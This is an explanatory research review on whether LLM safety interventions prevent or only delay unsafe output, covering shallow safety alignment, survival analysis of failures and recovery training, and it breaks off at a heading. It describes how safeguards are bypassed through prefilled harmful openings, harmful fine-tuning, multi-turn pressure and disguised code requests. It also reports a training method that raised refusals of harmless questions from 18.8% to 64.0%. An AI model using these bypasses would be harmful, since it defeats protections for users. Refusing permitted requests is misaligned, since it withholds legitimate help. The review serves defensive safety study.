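# Do safety interventions prevent unwanted behaviour in language models or only delay it?

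## What it means for a failure to be delayed and not prevented

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic build assistants from large language models, which are programs that continue text. These programs can also produce instructions for violence or dangerous medical advice, so developers add safety interventions. A safety intervention is a change to the model or its computation meant to stop unwanted output. Safety fine-tuning trains a model further to refuse harmful requests or answer them safely. Activation steering adds a chosen direction to a model's internal activations while it generates text. Unlearning is training meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data.

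Tests of all three mostly work the same way. An evaluator asks the model one question, reads a short answer and counts how often the answer is unacceptable. If the count falls after the intervention, the behaviour may be gone, or it may have moved to somewhere the evaluator did not look, such as the second page of a longer answer, the notes a reasoning model writes before answering, or the reply to a user's tenth message. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that ChatGPT's safeguards can be "less reliable in long interactions".

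### One token at a time

A model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary, given all the text so far. The software picks one token at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the loop with the opening "So long and thanks for". The most likely next token is "all", and once "all" is added, the most likely is "the". Each prediction therefore depends on the model's own earlier output as well as on the user's words.

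The model supplies P(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎), the probability of the t-th token of the answer given the prompt x and all earlier tokens of the answer. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these terms. Generating an answer this way does not settle in advance how it will go. After 300 harmless tokens, the model still draws token 301 from a distribution shaped by those 300 tokens. The depth of an answer is the number of tokens it contains so far. Experimenters can also write the opening of an answer themselves, called a prefill, and let the model continue from there.

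A conversation uses the same loop on a longer text. OpenAI's *Conversation state*, a guide for programmers, describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". To continue a conversation, the application resends the earlier user messages and model replies, followed by the new message. (OpenAI can store the history on its own servers, but it still bills the earlier tokens as input.) A turn is one user message and the model's reply, so at turn 20 the input normally includes nineteen of the model's own replies, including any concession it made at turn 6. Reasoning models also write a reasoning trace, which is working text that comes before the final answer, and its tokens count towards the same length limit.

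### What each intervention changes, and when

Safety fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its predictions, before anyone uses the model. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the version that OpenAI used for GPT-5. In a supervised stage, a model receives a safety policy with a request and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model removes the unsafe answers, and OpenAI trains on the rest with the policy text deleted, so that the model learns to apply the policy without having it in the prompt. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model responds to safety-related prompts, and each response earns a reward r = h × s, where h scores helpfulness and s scores safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation has s = 0, so it earns nothing however helpful it is. OpenAI's earlier models learned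 to choose between full compliance and refusal; this scheme also rewards a partial answer that stays general. The new weights apply at every token of every conversation, but how much they change the predictions may differ between token 10 and token 1,000.

Activation steering changes a model's activations, the numbers each layer computes to represent the text so far, without changing its weights. Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Activations*, break the method into steps: pick a concept, find the direction in activation space that corresponds to it, and add that direction at chosen layers during generation. A common way to find the direction is to subtract the activations on one set of prompts from those on a contrasting set. Switching steering off restores the original model. An operator can add the same direction at every position in an answer, but its effect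 may vary because, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) explains, it depends on the activations already present and on what the remaining layers do with them.

Unlearning, like fine-tuning, changes weights ahead of use. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, give the template that most optimisation-based methods share, which is to minimise

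λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + γΩ.

L_f is low when the model has lost the target data, L_r is low when it still does well on everything else, and Ω penalises large changes to the original weights. The multipliers set how much each term counts. Success means matching the model that the developer would have got by training without the data. Matching that model on a finite set of prompts does not establish success. The survey also distinguishes removal from "behavioral suppression", which blocks an output while the influence of the data may still be recoverable.

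### Onset, hazard and survival

Statisticians who study how long patients live or machines run have a language for failures that come sooner or later, called survival analysis. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-to-Inconsistency*, applied it to chatbots. They took questions that nine models had answered correctly, sent up to eight follow-up messages pressing each model to change its answer, and recorded the first round at which it gave way. The same quantities serve for unsafe output, with time running in steps that can be tokens, blocks of tokens or turns:

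- Onset, T, is the first step at which the output counts as a failure.
- The cumulative failure rate, F(t) = P(T ≤ t), is the share of answers or conversations that have failed by step t.
- Survival, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the share that have not.
- The hazard, h(t) = P(T = t given T ≥ t), is the chance of failing at step t for those that have got that far.

An answer survives to step t only by getting through every step on the way, so

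S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t)).

The horizon is the point at which observation stops, which was after eight follow-ups in that experiment. If a conversation has not failed by then, we know only that any onset would come later.

Measuring delay requires defining a step and a failure. Within a single answer, the steps can be tokens. *NExT-Guard* (2026) puts onset at the first unsafe token, as marked by human annotators in 300 responses. Two automatic detectors trained on token-level labels tended to raise the alarm before the unsafe content began, so the same answers would have had earlier onsets if a detector had been the judge. The steps can also be attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test in which an automated attacker gets n tries at the model, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. The success rate plotted against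 n is a survival curve.

Many multi-turn tests report the share of bad replies at each turn, which is neither F nor h. *TAF-MED* (2026) followed 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users seeking medical guidance said they meant to treat themselves. Replies were unsafe in 26.4% of conversations at the first turn, 63.0% at the second and 53.1% at the third. Although the share fell at the third turn, 71.6% of the conversations had by then contained at least one unsafe reply. Of the 2,915 conversations that began safely, 1,565 failed at the second turn, a hazard of 54%, and 224 of the remaining 1,350 failed at the third, a hazard of 17%.

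### A worked example

In an invented example, an untreated model asked for something harmful has a 5% chance of starting to produce harmful content in each block of 100 tokens, given that it has not already done so. This chance, called the hazard, is constant in the simplest case, so the share of answers that have not yet failed falls exponentially, halving about every 1,350 tokens. Intervention A halves the hazard throughout. Interventions B and C both prevent all failures for the first five blocks, after which the hazard is 6.6% under B and returns to 5% under C.

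| | Hazard per 100 tokens | Failed by 500 tokens | Failed by 1,000 | Failed by 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| A | 2.5% | 12% | 22% | 40% |
| B | 0 for five blocks, then 6.6% | 0% | 29% | 64% |
| C | 0 for five blocks, then 5% | 0% | 23% | 54% |

An evaluator who stops reading at 500 tokens will prefer B to A, because B's failure rate is 0% and A's is 12%. B's failure rate passes A's at around 800 tokens, and by 2,000 tokens B has prevented no failures. At 3,000 tokens it is slightly worse than no intervention (82% against 79%). Deferral means that later failures make up for the early ones avoided, so the cumulative failure rate catches up with the untreated model's. Prevention means that the cumulative failure rate stays below the untreated model's at every horizon that matters, as A's does here.

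How much a delay is worth depends on where outputs end. With A in place, 64% of answers have failed by 4,000 tokens, the same share as the untreated model reaches by 2,000. Halving a small constant hazard roughly doubles the number of tokens it takes to reach any given failure rate. In a text of unlimited length, any intervention that leaves a steady hazard, however small, only postpones the failure, but real outputs end. C shows the effect of length most plainly because it only shifts the untreated curve 500 tokens to the right. It completely protects a customer-service bot whose answers never exceed 500 tokens. At 2,000 tokens, it averts about one failure in six. At 5,000, the failure rate is 90% with C and 92% without it, so hardly any benefit is left.

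A result can combine delayed and prevented failures. *SaFeR-Steer* (2026), which trains models that handle images and text, tracks survival over ten dialogue turns and reports that its training "shifts failures toward later turns or full censoring". This means that some dialogues fail later and others do not fail within the ten turns. A ten-turn test cannot show whether failure in the second group was prevented or only delayed past the tenth turn.

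A large number of late failures doesn't prove a rebound like B's either. Under C, more than half of all answers fail between tokens 500 and 2,000, compared with roughly two in five for the untreated model, even though the hazard over that stretch is the same. The share is larger because more answers under C reach token 500 without having failed. Comparing hazards avoids this problem but introduces another, which has already complicated research on AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). Toby Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that agents fail at a constant hazard per minute of task length, measured by how long a human would need, then concluded in 2026 that the hazard declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) objects that a comparison across tasks cannot distinguish a hazard that changes within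 a task from differences between tasks.

The same trap exists for safety tests. If half of a set of prompts have a hazard of 10% per block and the other half have none, the pooled hazard starts at 5%, falls to 3.7% by the sixth block and ends near 1%. It falls because the vulnerable answers fail and drop out, not because any answer becomes safer. If an intervention blocks all failures for the first five blocks, as C does, the pooled hazard at block six is 5%, compared with 3.7% for the untreated model. No answer has become riskier, although the difference looks like a rebound. The cumulative rates are a better guide (40% with the intervention at 2,000 tokens, 44% without), but estimating them from real transcripts requires additional statistical methods because many transcripts stop before anything fails.

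Measured hazards vary in shape between models. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) had models play characters who must wait twenty simulated minutes without eating. GPT-4o-mini's hazard stayed low and almost flat. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen3-235B mostly gave in during the first two or three minutes. Llama 3.1 8B's hazard peaked early and then rose again from minute 14, a second rise that a ten-minute test would have missed.

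### Three things that resemble deferral

Unwanted content can disappear from a model's answer but remain in its reasoning trace. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied a common unlearning method to reasoning models and tested them on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Judged by the final answers, the method worked. However, a judge model classified 19.7% of one model's traces as still containing relevant information, ranging from background facts to support for the correct option. The trace comes before the answer, so this content is not delayed, and an evaluator will not find it by reading further into the answer.

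In *Chain of Risk*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2026) scored traces and answers separately for 15 reasoning models, on 41,000 prompts each. Average severity was higher in the trace for every model, but by at most 0.028 points on a five-point scale, because most prompts produced nothing serious in either. The severe cases include what they call leaks, in which the model reasons through harmful detail in the trace and then refuses in the answer. They had no comparison with models without safety training, so their figures cannot show that the training moved harmful content into the trace. Showing that would require scoring both stages with and without the intervention, and finding that failures fell in the answer, at every depth, but held steady or rose in the trace. This is worth testing because the reward that Yuan and his colleagues at OpenAI describe depends only on the prompt and the final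 response. When the *Chain of Risk* team tested their own steering method on three models, unsafe counts fell in both traces and answers, which is evidence against a move in that case.

A safeguard can also fail because of what the user says, and the number of turns may then matter little. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal. Across three models and two requests, 85–100% of first replies were safe. By the 51st reply, the share had fallen to 15–44%. Because turn number and accumulated pressure rise together in this design, Salmani and Lewis tried to separate their effects by rating the simulated user's messages too. From about the fifteenth or twentieth reply on, roughly half or more of those messages were rated safe, yet the assistant's replies kept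 getting worse. They attribute this to the history in the context, but warn that a message can pass a classifier and still pursue the harmful goal indirectly. They also had no untreated model for comparison, so the fall does not show whether a cumulative rate caught up.

A cleaner test fixes the number of turns and varies their content. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) placed one turn before a request on nine models. When that turn was a benign question the model had answered, compliance with the request fell on all nine. When it was an unrelated request the model had refused, compliance rose by 16.8 percentage points on Claude Opus 5 and fell by 12 to 31 points on five other models. An added turn can therefore raise or lower compliance, depending on its content. The converse experiment adds more turns but keeps them neutral. If the model stops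 refusing after twenty turns of small talk, pressure is not the cause, and running the same script on a model without the intervention would then show whether the intervention had only delayed the behaviour.

Finally, a model may get worse at everything when the text is very long. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents and found a median drop in accuracy of 10.4 percentage points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, though one model showed no drop. An unsafe reply at such lengths could be part of this general decline, which can be tested by asking harmless questions at the same positions. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) has a suitable design, with 999 true-or-false questions asked either at the start of a conversation or in the last of 6, 11, 16 or 21 turns. If a model still answers these correctly at the point where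 it stops refusing harmful requests, general decline is a poor explanation for the unsafe replies.

Whether a safeguard fails can also depend more on the form of the harmful request than on the length of the text around it. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), models responded safely to harmful requests stated outright 100% of the time with no surrounding text and 95% of the time with 64,000 tokens of it. When they had to piece the same goal together from fragments, safe responses averaged between 52% and 60% even without filler, and longer texts widened the gap.

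## Why safety training mostly changes the first words of an answer

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) measured how much safety fine-tuning changed two open models' predictions at each position in an answer. They found most of the change in the first few tokens and named this pattern shallow safety alignment. "Alignment" here means training a model to behave as its developers intend. If the pattern is general, a safeguard that does well in a short test may have little effect on the rest of the answer.

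### The change at each position

The measurement compares a base model, which has learned only to continue text, with the aligned model that the developer makes by fine-tuning it. Qi and colleagues used both versions of Meta's Llama-2-7B and Google's Gemma-7B. They took the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark and had a different model, whose safeguards had been removed, write a harmful answer to each. They then gave both versions the instruction and the first k − 1 tokens of the harmful answer, and compared their predictions for token k.

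Their yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(k) = Σᵥ P_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) × log [P_aligned(v | x, y₍<k₎) / P_base(v | x, y₍<k₎)]

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. D(k) is zero if the two versions make identical predictions, and it grows as the aligned model puts more probability on tokens that are unlikely under the base model. In an invented example, the aligned model gives a refusal word a 96% chance at the first position and the base model gives it 5%, which makes D(1) about 2.7. Qi and colleagues found that the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later for both Llama and Gemma. Deep in a harmful answer, the aligned model's next-token predictions are nearly the same as those of a model with no safety training.

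Small differences between the models can add up over a long text. If the aligned model had a 2% chance of breaking off into a refusal at each late token, and the base model had a 0.1% chance, the divergence at each token would be only 0.04, barely visible on the same graph as 2.7. Yet 87% of the aligned model's answers would break off within 100 tokens. A low curve therefore does not prove that the model fails to recover. In the two models that Qi and colleagues tested, however, the low curve coincided with weak recovery. When the aligned models continued from harmful openings, more than half of the continuations were harmful once the opening was long enough.

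A high divergence is harder to interpret than a low one because fine-tuning also teaches a model the manner of a chat assistant. Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which the difference also faded over the course of answers unrelated to safety. *EOPSA* (2026), which trains a student model to match a teacher's predictions, sorted the tokens on which the two diverged. Safety-related tokens made up 29% of them and accounted for 48% of the total divergence. The rest was mostly stylistic. A large divergence at token 200 may therefore mean that training changed the model's phrasing there but not its safety.

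### Starting a base model on a refusal

Qi and colleagues also tested how much safer a few opening words can make a model without safety training. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% with "I am unable". The researchers began the base models' answers with such phrases and let the models write the rest. GPT-4 graded each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful.

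| Share of harmful answers | No opening supplied | "I apologize" | "I am unable" | "I apologize, but I cannot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base | 68.6% | 14.4% | 8.1% | 2.1% |
| Llama-2-7B, aligned | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma-7B, base | 85.4% | 14.1% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Gemma-7B, aligned | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A model without safety training looks almost as safe as a trained one if its answer starts with a five-word refusal. In ordinary writing, people who say they cannot do something seldom go on to do it, and a model trained on enough text reproduces this pattern. Fine-tuning can therefore reach a low failure rate by making the refusal a likely opening, without changing how the model continues after it.

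The table also shows that training did somewhat more than this. When an answer began with "I apologize", the base Llama still went on to produce harmful content in one case out of seven, and the aligned Llama never did. Training must therefore have changed the model's predictions for at least a few tokens past those two words, which fits a change "a few tokens deep".

A test that scores whole answers cannot detect the shortcut. The probability of a harmful answer h has two factors, one for its first token and one for the rest:

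P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₍>1₎ | x, h₁)

Training can reduce the probability that a model produces the first token of a harmful answer to 0 and leave the probability that it completes the answer after that token at 1. The product of these probabilities is 0, so the model passes a safety test, although it would complete the harmful answer every time if something else supplied the first token.

Common training methods do nothing to discourage this. People who write example answers for a model to imitate do not write half a harmful answer and then a refusal. Qi and colleagues tested adding such examples as a remedy. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for answers it generates itself, so once it always opens with a refusal, it no longer produces the harmful openings that would expose the weakness.

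Qi and colleagues then tested how quickly further training removes the safeguard by fine-tuning the aligned Llama on 100 harmful examples. After six updates to the weights, the share of harmful answers had risen from 1.5% to 87.9%. Both the updates and the resulting changes in prediction were largest at the first few token positions. By the end of training, the share was 88.9%, but it was 4.6% when they repeated the training with a penalty for changing the model's original predictions, applied mainly to the first five tokens. This is stronger evidence than the divergence curve because it comes from an intervention that limited changes to the opening and preserved most of the safety.

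All these measurements come from two small models released in 2023 and 2024. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, concludes that the evidence is consistent with shallow alignment in selected models and settings, but does not show that fine-tuning changes only style. Outsiders cannot repeat the comparison on most commercial models because it requires the full next-token probabilities of both the base and aligned versions.

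### Why the later tokens of a refusal teach so little

Safety training mostly changes the first words of an answer, even though the training examples contain whole refusals, often hundreds of tokens long, and the loss counts every token. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) trace this to how easily a base model can predict the rest of a refusal once the first words are given.

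Training on a token changes a model's weights more when the model gave that token a low probability. After a harmful request followed by "I apologize, but I", a base model already gives "cannot" a high probability, so training on "cannot" hardly changes the weights. The opening "I apologize" is improbable, so training on it changes them a lot. Lyu and colleagues call the underlying property autoregressive consistency. A base model has it on a set of texts if, for every text and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c after which the model always gives the actual next token a probability above 1 − ε. Any finite text meets this definition trivially, since t_c can be its last token, so the definition is useful only for comparing how early t_c comes for a given ε.

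From this assumption they derive a limit on learning in three steps.

1. A model turns raw scores, called logits, into probabilities. If one token already has a probability above 1 − ε, changing the logits slightly can change the probabilities only a little. The matrix of these sensitivities has a size (its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries) below √(2ε).
2. The logits depend on the weights, and Lyu and colleagues assume that this dependence has a size of at most C. By the chain rule, the gradient of the next-token probabilities with respect to the weights is then smaller than C√(2ε).
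3. The training loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token. Its gradient is the gradient of p divided by p, so each late token contributes less than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε).

The proof covers supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimisation, a method that raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. It does not cover reinforcement learning of the kind that OpenAI used for GPT-5. An induction extends the argument over many updates. If one update barely changes the predictions late in an answer, they keep the base model's high confidence, which limits how much the next update can change them. This part also assumes that the updates are small enough in total, so the conclusion that late predictions barely change follows partly from that assumption.

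The strength of the bound depends on ε. If the base model gives each late token a 98% chance, then ε = 0.02 and the bound is C√0.04 = 0.2C, which is a real restriction. Lyu and colleagues measured these probabilities in Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. The average rose steeply over the first positions and then levelled off near 0.5. With ε = 0.5, the bound is C√1 = C, which adds no restriction because the same limit holds for any token at any position, however surprising. At the confidence these models show, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any suppression of late learning. The researchers describe the measurement as support for a softer version of their assumption and point out that 0.5 is high for ordinary language, where many wordings would do equally well.

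A more direct calculation explains part of the effect. The gradient of −log p with respect to the logits is the vector of predicted probabilities with 1 subtracted at the correct token, and its length is at most √2 × (1 − p). The loss gradient is therefore at most 1.41C for a token to which the base model assigned almost no probability, 0.71C at p = 0.5 and 0.03C at p = 0.98. So the upper bound for a typical late token is about half the bound for a very improbable first token.

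However, the proof does not show that the opening tokens contribute most of the gradient in a long refusal. Its bound on the late tokens' combined contribution is the bound for one token multiplied by the number of late tokens. For 300 late tokens at ε = 0.02, this comes to about 61C, while five maximally surprising opening tokens can contribute at most 7C. The late tokens may contribute less than their bound, for instance if their gradients partly cancel, but the proof does not establish that they do. The case for concentration therefore has to rest on measurements: the rise in the base model's confidence after the first few tokens, the divergence curves, and the large early gradients that Qi and colleagues saw when they fine-tuned in the opposite direction.

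*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) offers a rival explanation, that sequential training itself concentrates the changes in the first tokens. Early tokens form part of the context for all later ones, so the weights behind them receive learning signal from many terms of the loss, while the signal from later tokens is diluted as it passes through a longer context. One difficulty is that a language model uses the same weights at every position, so there is no separate set of "early" weights to collect the signal. Safety examples whose later tokens surprise the base model should produce deeper changes if predictability is the cause, but shallow ones, like any other safety examples, if sequential training is.

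### Training on reasoning about the request

*FalseReject*, a dataset from Ohio State University and Amazon, is relevant to that disagreement. Its 15,000 training examples pair harmless questions that sound dangerous with answers to them. Each answer sets out the safe and unsafe readings of the question, responds to the safe one in detail, explains what would be risky and closes with a caution. Such an answer is harder for a base model to predict from its first sentence than a stock refusal is.

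In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned three base models on 1,300 of these examples mixed with 12,000 general ones, then measured the same KL divergence as Qi's team. For Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the divergence from the base model stayed high past the fifth token, well above that of the developers' own aligned versions. For Qwen-2.5-7B, it peaked at the start but still remained above that of the developer's version afterwards. All these models were trained with a sequential loss and differ only in data and training recipe, so the result favours predictability over sequential training as the cause.

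The divergence Zhang and colleagues measured is weaker evidence about safety because they used 1,000 refusals of harmless questions, whereas Qi's team used harmful answers. Zhang and colleagues' training teaches models to answer harmless questions, so a high divergence deep in a refusal may reflect a tendency to answer them. It does not show that the model would abandon a harmful answer at the same depth. The official and new versions also differ in all their training data, so some of the gap could reflect the kind of style differences that *EOPSA* found. However, Zhang and colleagues also reported that their models resisted several kinds of attack at least as well as before, including attacks that supply the opening of an answer. This is more direct support for a deeper safeguard.

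Developers can also move the change to a different part of the output without spreading it over more tokens. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains a model to write an assessment of the conversation and a decision before it replies. The trained model then differs from the base model mainly in the assessment and decision, rather than in the opening words of a refusal. When the experimenters overwrote the decision, the reply became safer or less safe depending on which decision they put in, so the reply still depends on a small number of tokens. The location of the change seems to depend heavily on the form of the training text.

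### Reasoning models

A reasoning model's first token usually starts a thought rather than a refusal. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied three models that DeepSeek made by training smaller Llama and Qwen models on the output of its large reasoning model, R1. They extracted directions associated with refusal from ordinary chat models of the same families, then measured how strongly each model's activations pointed along them. While the models read a harmful request, this refusal signal in the reasoning models partly matched that in the chat models. At the first generated token, it stayed strong in the chat models but fell sharply in the reasoning models.

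The models were compared by how much the gap between the two signals widened from the last token of the prompt to the first token of the output, divided by the signals' average magnitude. Over 100 harmful prompts per pair, this widening averaged 189% for the 8B model, 100% for the 14B model and only 20% for the 7B model.

They then changed the opening and let the model write the rest. Starting the trace with one safety-related word cut the share of harmful responses on a standard benchmark from 49.2% to 20.1% in the 7B model, and from 37.4% to 4.5% in the 8B model. Openings of up to eight tokens did no better overall. The first token strongly influences the response, but the drop in the signal does not determine whether the model refuses, since most responses began with a word like "Okay" even when the model went on to refuse.

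This collapse shows that the opening of the trace matters a great deal in models that learned to reason by imitation. It resembles shallow alignment but isn't the same thing. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) note in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that DeepSeek documents no safety-specific training for the distilled models, so the collapse can't be used to show where safety training makes its changes.

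Yamaguchi and colleagues looked for the point in a trace at which the outcome becomes fixed. They cut traces off after each sentence, had the model complete each fragment ten times and measured how much the outcomes varied. For the distilled 8B model, outcomes often stopped varying after the first sentence. In one case, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.00 and 0.98 out of 1, over 15 completions each. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, which did receive safety training that teaches it to reason about a written policy, the outcome became fixed gradually over the trace. The comparison uses 32 prompts per model, chosen because their outcomes depended on the trace, and the models differ in size as well as training. It therefore only suggests that safety training on reasoning spreads the decision over more tokens.

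In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) locate the failure at the end of the reasoning trace. They trained a simple classifier to predict refusal from a model's activations and applied it at every token. In poorly aligned reasoning models, the predicted chance of refusal rose during the trace, held steady, and then fell sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Better-aligned models showed little or no drop. Scaling down about 3% of the attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, brought the share of harmful answers below 10% in the affected models.

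Yin and colleagues found a refusal signal that lasts through most of the trace, while Yang and colleagues found one that drops sharply at the trace's first token. Both teams included the distilled 7B and 8B models, but they measured different things. Yang's team took its directions from chat models. Yin's team trained its classifier on final-token activations and stretched every trace to a common length, which could hide a one-token dip. Neither result fits the idea that safety simply fades with depth, because the sudden changes come where the model moves from the prompt to the trace, or from the trace to the answer.

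### Disturbed and undisturbed answers

Whether a shallowly aligned model starts safely and goes wrong later depends on what happens to the opening of its answer, though people often take shallow alignment to imply that it will. The late part of the KL curve describes how the aligned model would continue after k tokens of a harmful answer. It doesn't measure how often an answer gets that far, which almost never happens if the model refuses at once.

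Figures from Qi and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how much harm a changed opening alone could prevent. The base Llama-2-7B model gave harmful answers in 68.6% of cases, but in only 2.1% to 16.4% when its answers were made to begin with one of several refusals. Suppose fine-tuning did nothing except make 96.1% of answers open with a refusal. Even if the other 3.9% were all harmful, the total would be between 6% and 20%. Over answers of the length tested, changing only the opening would therefore prevent most of the harmful answers. Autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue a harmful answer or a refusal as it began, also suggests that an undisturbed refusal should rarely turn harmful.

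The prediction changes if something other than the model's sampling alters the text. Lyu and colleagues found that even a long refusal can turn harmful when someone interferes with it partway, though they may overstate the rate because they counted a continuation as harmful if it contained no stock refusal phrase within 50 tokens. A model whose safety training is shallow has little to return it to refusing after such interference. Random sampling can also cause a failure by drawing an unlikely opening, but that failure begins at the start of an answer and becomes more likely with repeated attempts, not as the answer gets longer.

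Late failure without interference is most plausible when the answer doesn't open with a refusal. A request may look harmless at first, or have a legitimate part that the model answers before reaching the dangerous detail. The answer then lacks the protection of an opening "I cannot", and if training left the later predictions unchanged, the model is as likely as the base model to produce the dangerous detail at that point. This matters more for models trained to give safe partial answers, like GPT-5, than for the Llama and Gemma models in Qi's experiments, which opened nearly every reply to a harmful request with a stock refusal.

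## Methods meant to keep a model safe later in an answer

Ordinary safety training barely changes a model's predictions later in an answer, so little prevents a model that has started a harmful answer from continuing it. Some researchers therefore train models to refuse partway through a harmful answer. Others use software to check the text as the model writes it. Each method may stop the model from continuing, or it may only mean that a longer or differently placed harmful passage is needed to make the model continue.

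### Training a model to recover

After measuring how shallow the change is, Qi and colleagues also tried to extend it further into the answer. They used 256 training examples, each with a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. For each example they drew a number k, which was 0 half the time and otherwise a number from 1 to 100. The model received the request and the first k tokens of the harmful answer, and learned to continue with the refusal by minimising −log P(r | x, h₍≤k₎). To limit side effects, they gave these examples a weight of 0.2 in the loss and the other 0.8 to ordinary requests, paired with the answers that Llama-2-7B-Chat already produced.

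The share of harmful continuations fell from 42.1% to 2.8% with a 5-token harmful opening, and from 57.0% to 4.5% with a 40-token one. The model's win rate on a test of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. The training used openings of up to 100 tokens, but the tests went only up to 40, so the length at which the model stops recovering is unknown.

In a longer test, Lyu and colleagues trained the same Llama model to recover from 50-token harmful openings, then tried openings of 25 to 100 tokens. They also placed the harmful passage partway through a refusal. The table gives the share of continuations they counted as harmful. It includes results for their own method, adversarial safety alignment.

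| Length of harmful passage | 25 tokens | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At the start of the answer** | | | | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 75.3% | 80.4% | 81.6% | 84.3% |
| Recovery training | 3.8% | 9.0% | 13.2% | 20.9% |
| Adversarial safety alignment | 6.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% | 21.2% |
| **Partway through a refusal** | | | | |
| Ordinary refusal training | 76.6% | 80.4% | 83.6% | 85.8% |
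| Recovery training | 18.4% | 22.3% | 27.6% | 34.3% |
| Adversarial safety alignment | 2.7% | 3.4% | 4.8% | 5.9% |

After recovery training, this model's failures become steadily more common as the harmful passage gets longer, with no sudden jump past the 50 tokens used in training. Llama-3.1-8B's failures did jump, from 4.2% at 50 tokens to 20.6% at 75, when the passage was at the start of the answer. Failures are also more common when the passage interrupts a refusal, which never happened in training. The learned recovery therefore depends on both the length and the position of the harmful text.

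Adversarial safety alignment aims to make a model refuse wherever harmful text appears in its answer. For each request, it makes 32 versions of a refusal, each cut off at a random point and followed by a 50-token harmful passage. It scores each version by comparing the probability the model gives to the rest of the harmful answer with the probability it gives to the most likely of four short refusals. The model then trains on the version that most favours the harmful answer, with the original refusal as the target. This nearly removes the weakness to harmful text inserted partway through a refusal, but at the start of an answer the method's advantage over recovery training depends on the model. After 100 harmful tokens at the start, the two methods are level on Llama-2, while adversarial safety alignment does better on Llama-3.1-8B (23.1% harmful continuations against 29.0%) and worse on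 Gemma-2-9B (29.2% against 22.6%). Sensitivity to the length of the harmful text remains, possibly because the search covers many positions but only one length.

### Refusal at every position

Yuan, Jiao and colleagues (2025), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, train the model on every token of the harmful answer at once. Their method, decoupled refusal training, minimises

−log P(r | x, h₍<k₎) − Σₜ log P("sorry" | x, h₍<t₎).

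The term on the left is recovery training, with k drawn at random from the whole length of the harmful answer. The sum on the right raises the probability of "sorry" at every position, so a 300-token harmful answer trains the switch to refusing at 300 positions instead of one. The harmful tokens are never targets, so the model does not learn to write them.

The most telling result comes from an attack that hides a harmful request in a code-completion task, so that the danger becomes recognisable only as the model fills in the code. This is when shallow training should leave a model most exposed. After ordinary safety training, Llama-3-70B gave harmful answers to 86.0% of these requests. The rate was 88.0% with only the recovery term added, 28.0% with only the "sorry" term, and 21.5% with both. Training the model to recover from a supplied bad start therefore did not help when the model began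 the harmful content itself, whereas training at every position prevented most of the harmful answers.

The method also changes where in an answer the model refuses. Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, given 800 attack prompts, refused 441 times within the first five tokens and twice after that. In models trained with the "sorry" term, 22.3% of responses contained a refusal word after the 30th token. Because a late refusal does little good if harmful steps come before it, Yuan, Jiao and colleagues recounted their results, treating any response with a harmful step as a failure. The average failure rate over six attacks rose only from 8.8% to 9.5%, so most refusals came before any harmful step.

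The training also made the model refuse many more harmless requests. On XSTest, a set of safe questions that sound dangerous, the refusal rate rose from 18.8% to 64.0%. Adding 200 XSTest questions to the training data brought it back to 18.0%, but the average attack success rate rose from 8.8% to 13.2%. The remaining test questions came from the same collection, so the fix may work less well on other borderline requests. All these tests used single-turn conversations.

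### Harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens

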